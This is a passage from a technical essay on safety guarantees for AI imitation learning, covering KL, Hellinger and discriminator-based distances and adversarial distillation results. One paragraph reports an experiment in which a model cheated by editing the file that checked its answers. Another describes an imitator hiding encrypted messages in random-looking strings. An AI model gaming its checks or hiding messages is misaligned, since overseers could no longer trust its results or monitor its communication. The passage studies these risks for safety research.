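A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, which avoids the zeros that make KL infinite, but common practices such as greedy decoding and limits on response length can reintroduce them. Ma and colleagues train with random sampling and then evaluate their students with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A greedy student has only one response to each prompt, so its forward KL from any teacher that varies its responses is infinite. A limit on the student's response length also makes forward KL infinite if the teacher sometimes exceeds it.

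The reverse KL can be infinite because of a harmless difference. If a person never types a certain rare character and the imitator produces it with probability 10^(−9) at each token, the reverse KL is infinite. Yet the character appears in only about two of every million 2,000-token texts, and it changes the total variation by only about two millionths.

### Smoothness and invertibility for discrete tokens

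The theorems for total variation assume smooth densities, and tokens have no derivatives. The closest substitute is a limit c on how much the log ratio changes when one token changes. If the distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, then

J ≤ c · W1(P, Q)

In the two-word example, c is 0.282 and W1 is 140 tokens. Their product is exactly J. In real text, c may be very large, because changing an early word can alter the probability of everything after it.

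With this distance, different texts are always at least 1 apart, so total variation is at most W1 without any smoothness condition. But W1 has to be extremely small for this bound to be useful. Removing the word "not" can make a safe instruction dangerous, so a dangerous text may be only one token away from an ordinary one. The bound for an event is then Q(E) ≤ P(E) + W1, and limiting Q(E) to ten in a million requires a W1 of about 0.00001 tokens.

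A network cannot map continuous noise one to one onto a finite set of texts, so invertibility in the original sense is impossible. Language models have a computable density without invertibility, but they lack the protection it gives against memorized samples, so their architecture lets them give almost all their probability to texts from the training set.

Models that write private reasoning before they answer also lack a computable density. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and that sum has too many terms to compute. The private reasoning could also contain a random seed that determines the visible answer, as in a pseudorandom generator.

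### Keys, hashes and ciphertext

People regularly paste cryptographically generated text. Suppose a person sends encrypted yes-or-no answers, each consisting of a fresh 128-bit random number and a 128-bit encrypted block. For a fixed key, there are 2^129 possible messages among the 2^256 strings of that length. If the imitator sends 256 random bits instead, total variation is 1 − 2^(−127), the forward KL is 88 nats when both answers are equally likely, and the reverse KL is infinite. Yet if the encryption is secure, no efficient discriminator without the key can tell the difference.

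A hash is a short code computed from a file. If the file appears in the same text, anyone can recompute the hash, and so can a network of moderate size. So if the class contains such a network, an imitator that invents the hash has a large neural-network distance from the person. But ordinary training is unlikely to find that network, so the measured distance can still be small.

An imitator that makes up a hash or a ciphertext is mainly less useful, not less safe. It would be more dangerous if the imitator inserted an encrypted message where the person would paste a random password or identifier. The person would never do this, but the message could look just as random, so only someone with the key could recognize it, as with undetectable watermarks. Someone would probably have to build such an imitator on purpose.

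### How good were the discriminators?

All the guarantees require the best discriminator in the class, and recent work on adversarial distillation gives some idea of how close training comes to it. Chi and colleagues trained students with 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using about 200,000 of its responses. The discriminator started as a copy of the student with an added output for the score. They trained the student by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as the reward.

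Chi and colleagues evaluated the students mainly with quality scores from another model, GPT-4o. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 and the teacher 51.7. In almost all human comparisons, annotators preferred the adversarially trained students more than half the time, both over the original models and over students trained directly on the teacher's responses. Chi and colleagues did not measure KL or total variation, but their other measurements show that a student can match the teacher's quality while its responses are distributed differently. The student's responses averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329. If no response exceeded the students' limit of 1,536 tokens, this difference alone implies a total variation of at least 0.07. The student trained directly on the teacher's responses averaged 319 tokens and had more overlap with the teacher in short phrases,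 but its quality score was lower, at 50.6.

Chi and colleagues also tried a frozen discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, so the discriminator's score did not measure how close the student was to the teacher. Updating the discriminator throughout training prevented this. Larger discriminators, which in theory should strengthen the guarantee, slightly lowered the quality scores. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

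Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's response above a fresh response from the current student. In one training run with the method of Chi and colleagues, it was right 89.4% of the time on average. This implies a large total variation t between the teacher's and student's response distributions. With probability (1 − t)², both responses come from the part that the two distributions share, where any discriminator is right only half the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so 89.4% requires an average t of at least 0.54. The true average may be lower, because the discriminator had probably seen the same teacher responses earlier in training and could have memorized some of them.

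In the same run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a minimum of 41.4%. At those points, its score suggested that the student was at least as close to the teacher as the teacher's own responses. Since a true distance can't be negative, the discriminator had fallen behind the student.

Ma and colleagues reduced these dips to one by taking half of the discriminator's training examples from earlier versions of the student. The average accuracy was 90.3%, and judges rated the students 1 to 2 percentage points higher. However, the ideal discriminator then compares the teacher with a mixture of old and new students. In their example, the teacher gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The log ratios of teacher to student probability for the two responses differ by 2.77. If earlier students gave both responses equal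 probability, using the mixture lowers this difference to 2.01. This may make training steadier, but the discriminator no longer estimates the distance between the teacher and the current student.

Even an accurate discriminator can be far from the log ratio. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the discriminator gave nearly equal scores to all eight student responses to a prompt in about 8.5% of cases, and this rate barely changed over 1,500 training steps. They prove that equal student scores minimize the Bradley–Terry loss when the teacher score and the average student score are fixed.

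This seems to conflict with the theorem of Ma and colleagues, in which the ideal scores differ from response to response. But that theorem averages over every response the teacher might give, whereas the training data contain only one teacher response per prompt. A discriminator can separate teacher from student almost perfectly on these data by recognizing that one response and scoring all others alike, without learning which of the student's responses the teacher might also have written.

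### Imitating human writing

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models partly on human demonstrations. Their reward multiplies a test of success by the discriminator's estimated probability that a person produced the output, so even perfect training would not reproduce P exactly. In a story-writing experiment, a discriminator given the full stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. Training became more stable, but the discriminator could no longer detect differences that the summaries left out.

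GPT-5.5 labeled 200 stories by 15 features, such as genre and pacing, and the comparison between the model and people averaged the total variation of the individual features. The paper's method came closer to the human distribution than training on success alone, which gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. But a model can match people on each feature and still combine the features differently. The sample is also small. Two sets of 200 stories from the same source would typically differ in total variation by about 0.06 on a feature with three equally likely values and by 0.12 on one with ten. A behavior that occurs once in a million stories would almost certainly not appear in the sample.

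Another of their experiments supports Arbital's argument in a favorable case. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that checked its answers. The demonstrations came from another AI model, o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating. Training on the flawed test alone led to cheating rates above 96%, even with a penalty for moving away from a model trained on the demonstrations. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, though cheating rose briefly around step 30 before falling back. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had by then learned to recognize cheating as a sign that an output came from the model. If so, it corrected cheating only after it had become common, and a safety argument about catastrophes cannot rely on correction that comes so late.

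An imitator can be close to the person it imitates even when these conditions fail, because they are sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary for closeness. For example, if Q equals P, the log ratio is 0 everywhere and so is its variation norm, however large the norms of other members of the family. Bai and colleagues' generators came close to some targets that the paper's theorems did not cover. An imitator of a person might do equally well, but a small neural-network distance would not establish that.

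## Would training on likelihood give a stronger guarantee?

Most language models learn to imitate human writing without a discriminator. Training raises the probability that the model gives to texts people have written, by minimizing the log loss, the average of −log q(x) over samples x from P. Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits this average into two parts:

E_P[−log q(X)] = E_P[−log p(X)] + KL(P||Q)

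The first part is the entropy of P, which does not depend on the model, so any reduction in the log loss reduces the forward KL by the same amount. If the loss falls from 5,000 to 4,990 nats per text, the forward KL falls by 10 nats, even if no discriminator of reasonable size could detect the improvement.

Training on likelihood requires a model with a computable density, which rules out most GAN generators. The forward KL is also unknown, because nobody knows the entropy of human behavior. Shannon's guessing experiments of 1951 placed the entropy of printed English between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. For a text of 8,000 letters, those limits are about 3,900 nats apart. Log loss can rank two models by forward KL, as in the Flow-GAN comparison, but without knowing the entropy we cannot use it to certify that the better one is close to P. A neural-network distance has the opposite problem,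 because its value for a perfect imitator is known to be 0, but a value near 0 does not guarantee that an imitator is close to perfect.

The entropy is known or can be estimated in some special cases. If the demonstrator always responds to the same situation in the same way, the entropy of its responses is 0 and the log loss equals the forward KL. If the demonstrator is a language model whose probabilities are accessible, one can estimate its entropy from samples.

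### A guarantee in Hellinger distance

A standard statistical result guarantees closeness without the entropy, provided that the model family contains P. It uses the Hellinger distance h, whose square is

h² = Σ ( √p(x) − √q(x) )²

with the sum over all outputs x. This equals 2 minus twice the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the measure of overlap used earlier for long texts, so h² runs from 0 to 2. Total variation lies between h²/2 and h.

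Suppose the family has N models, P is one of them, and training finds the model with the lowest log loss on n independent texts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the bound

h² ≤ 2 log(N/η) / n

which holds with probability at least 1 − η. The proof is short. For any model Q, the average of √(q(x)/p(x)) under P is the overlap, 1 − h²/2. Multiplying these square roots over n independent texts gives a product whose average is (1 − h²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). If Q fits the sample at least as well as P does, the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most e^(−nh²/2). Adding up these probabilities over all N models shows that, except with probability η, every model that violates the bound fits the sample worse than P. Training would then not choose it.

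For example, a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so log N is about 11 million. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1, we need h² ≤ 0.01, which takes about 2.2 billion texts. In the earlier calculation, 880 million samples were enough to fool every million-parameter discriminator at a tolerance of 0.1, but total variation could still be almost 1. If the family contains P and training finds the best model in it, likelihood training therefore guarantees far more with a similar amount of data.

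This guarantee does not extend to the forward KL, even though log loss measures it. Suppose P produces an event E once in a million texts, and the family contains P and a model Q that never produces E but otherwise matches P. A sample of 100,000 texts has a 90% chance of containing no instance of E. If it contains none, Q fits the sample slightly better, so training chooses Q. Then h² is about one millionth, but the forward KL is infinite. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that no method can guarantee a small forward KL for general model families without limits on the densities.

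### Does imitation get worse with length?

Foster and colleagues apply the Hellinger bound to behavior cloning, which trains an imitator to predict a demonstrator's recorded actions. The usual worry is that a small mistake takes the imitator into a situation absent from the recordings, where it makes more mistakes. Older analyses, based on wrong predictions at each step, gave a bound on the imitator's loss of reward that grew in proportion to the number of steps.

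With log loss this factor disappears, because adding up the loss over the steps gives the log loss of the whole sequence. If total reward lies between 0 and R and the demonstrator is deterministic, Foster and colleagues prove that the imitator loses at most 4Rh² of reward. With h² = 0.01, this bound is 4% of the maximum reward, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. Length can still matter through N, because log N grows with the number of steps if each step has its own parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at every step, so its log N need not grow this way.

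The guarantee is weaker for a demonstrator whose actions vary, as people's do. The loss of reward can then be of order Rh instead of Rh², so h² = 0.01 allows a loss of about 10% of the maximum. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this slower rate in general, even if it can question the demonstrator during training.

Foster and colleagues used neural networks as demonstrators in their experiments, including one that controlled a simulated walking figure and one that played the Atari game BeamRider. In both tasks, the loss of reward did not grow significantly with task length, but it did grow in a task that required closing a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the demonstrator, since longer bracket sequences needed a more complex network. Every imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so some setting of its weights was certain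 to reproduce the demonstrator exactly, which can't be guaranteed when the demonstrator is a person.

### When the person is outside the family

Without realizability, minimizing log loss can select a bad model even when the family contains a good one. Suppose a person writes texts of 2,000 tokens, and one text in a thousand is all dashes while the rest are ordinary. Two models write ordinary words exactly as the person does but ignore earlier dashes. At every position, model A inserts a dash with probability one in a million, and model B with probability one in a thousand.

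| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts containing a stray dash | 0.2% | 86% |
| Total variation from the person | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 27.6 | 15.8 |

Model B has the lower log loss, even though most of its texts contain a dash that the person would not have typed. Model A's loss on a text made only of dashes is 27,600 nats, enough to outweigh its advantage on a thousand ordinary texts. A discriminator that detects a dash among ordinary words would rank the models correctly. A richer model family would also avoid the error, because a model that could condition on the preceding dashes would learn to continue them.

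Rohatgi and colleagues measure this kind of failure by the ratio of the trained model's h² to that of the best model in the family. With unlimited data, this ratio can be as large as the table shows, up to constants. In the table, H is the number of tokens, and W is the largest ratio between the person's and a model's probability for any single token.

| Method | Trained model's h² relative to the best |
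|---|---|
| Log loss, no limit on W | unbounded |
| Log loss | H log W |
| Any loss that trains each position separately, in the worst case | at least H |
| ρ-estimator | constant |

The third row comes from a construction in which the best model's h² is only 2^(−H), which is still negligible when multiplied by H. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their result for log loss itself does not depend on such tiny errors.

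The ρ-estimator, which they take from Baraud and Birgé, compares each model q with every rival q′ in the family. It averages the following score over the human texts and chooses the model whose strongest rival has the lowest average:

tanh( ¼ log( q′(x)/q(x) ) )

The score always lies between −1 and 1, so a single strange text cannot dominate the average. In the dash example, model B's average score as a rival to A is −0.46, and A's as a rival to B is +0.46, so the estimator chooses A. The rivals resemble the discriminators of Bai and colleagues, which also computed log-density ratios between members of the family. But searching over pairs of models reintroduces the kind of min-max problem that likelihood training had avoided, and Rohatgi and colleagues consider the search impractical for large families.

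They also give evidence that no efficient method can do nearly as well. They study a simplified language model that computes next-token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. The proof assumes that learning parities with noise is hard. This is the cryptographic problem of recovering a secret bit string from random sums of its bits when some of the sums are wrong. Under this assumption, roughly, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly than every power of H, though a ratio such as √H remains possible. For two-word vocabularies and features of bounded size, they construct a polynomial-time algorithm that reduces the ratio to order H/K for any fixed K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

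The hardness result does not cover distillation from a teacher whose probabilities p(x) are available, which a human demonstrator cannot supply. With such a teacher, one can train the student q by maximizing the average of log(q(x) + p(x)) over the teacher's texts. Adding p(x) prevents an enormous loss on texts to which the student gives almost no probability. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this keeps the ratio constant, although they do not expect an efficient implementation in general.

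### One direction of KL or both

The log-ratio bound limits the sum of the forward and reverse KL. Log loss measures only the forward KL, which puts a looser limit on how often an imitator does things the person never would. The Hellinger distance is symmetric but no stricter about this than the forward KL. An imitator that copies the person perfectly 99% of the time, and otherwise does something the person would never do, has an h² of only about 0.01. If an event has probability one in a million under P, guaranteeing that it has probability at most ten in a million under Q requires an h² of at most 0.0000047. Reaching that h² takes about 5 × 10^12 texts for the family with a million weights.

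The advantage of the log-ratio bound comes partly from its assumptions. With bounded discriminators, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers only bounded log ratios, which already rules out a Q that produces anything with probability zero under P. With the same limit on the log ratio, likelihood training also controls both directions. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a lemma of Yang and Barron that bounds the forward KL by (2 + log W)h² if p/q never exceeds W, where p and q are now the probabilities of whole texts. Exchanging P and Q gives the same bound for the reverse KL. If the log ratio always lies between −B and B, then

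J ≤ 2(2 + B) · h²

where J is the sum of the two KL divergences.

For a 2,000-token text with log ratios of up to 5 nats per token, B is 10,000. With likelihood training, guaranteeing J ≤ 0.1 then requires h² to be at most 0.000005, which takes about 4 × 10^12 texts for a realizable family with a million weights. For the same guarantee, the log-ratio bound requires a neural-network distance of at most 0.00001. The formula used for the finite list gives about 3 × 10^17 texts for discriminators with a million parameters and L = 1. Both text counts are upper limits on the data needed, but likelihood training has the better rate because h² shrinks like 1/n, while the sampling error of the neural-network distance shrinks like 1/√n.

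### The case for a weaker distance

Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017) reject the premise that a stronger distance makes a better training objective. In *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*, they argue that the objective should reflect what the generator is for. One can adapt a neural-network distance to that purpose by choosing the discriminator's architecture, whereas KL has no such setting. For example, a convolutional discriminator may be insensitive to slight distortions that no viewer would notice but still detect blur.

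Theis and colleagues found that likelihood is a poor guide to image quality. Suppose, for example, that a generator produces a perfect sample from the data distribution P 1% of the time and noise otherwise. It gives every output at least a hundredth of its probability under P, so its forward KL is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, too little to notice in most comparisons of test loss, even though 99% of the images are noise.

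Huang and colleagues also cite theory from structured prediction, where a program predicts many labels at once. In the setting of Osokin and colleagues, with 100 yes-or-no labels, the bound on the number of training examples is proportional to 2^100 if a prediction counts only when every label is right, but to 100 if each correct label earns partial credit. This supports the idea that weaker goals can be much easier to learn, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that extending the result to generative models is not straightforward.

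In one of their experiments, each training image showed five handwritten digits that added up to 25. There are 5,631 such combinations, and they withheld a fifth of them from training. They compared a Wasserstein GAN with a variational autoencoder, which maximizes a lower bound on likelihood, using the same generator architecture for both. The sums of the GAN's digits clustered more closely around 25, though they were still far from consistently equal to it. The GAN also produced more of both the training and the withheld combinations. On handwritten eights at a resolution of 512 × 512 pixels, the GAN's images were sharp, while the autoencoder's were blurry.

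These comparisons do not isolate the effect of likelihood. In the workshop version of the paper, Huang, Berard and colleagues (2018) attribute the blur partly to the autoencoder's likelihood, which treats each image as a smooth prediction plus independent Gaussian noise in every pixel. A model with a more flexible density might do better with the same objective. Flow-GAN is a cleaner comparison because it used the same generator architecture for both objectives, and adversarial training again gave better-looking samples than likelihood training.

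Their argument is sound when someone can specify in advance which differences matter. Rohatgi and colleagues note that total variation equals the most reward an imitator can lose under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. If the discriminators can compute every relevant reward function, the imitator can lose at most the neural-network distance. For the digit images, a discriminator that reads the digits and checks their sum would directly limit how often the generator breaks the rule. Rohatgi and colleagues also say that information-theoretic distances may be too pessimistic when the reward has a known structure.

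For open-ended imitation, nobody can list all the relevant reward functions. We imitate a person partly to reproduce precautions that no one thought to write down, and a discriminator fitted to a stated task may be insensitive to them. Viewers would care little about the small distortions a discriminator misses in a picture, but a small edit that it misses in a text could be the removal of a warning.
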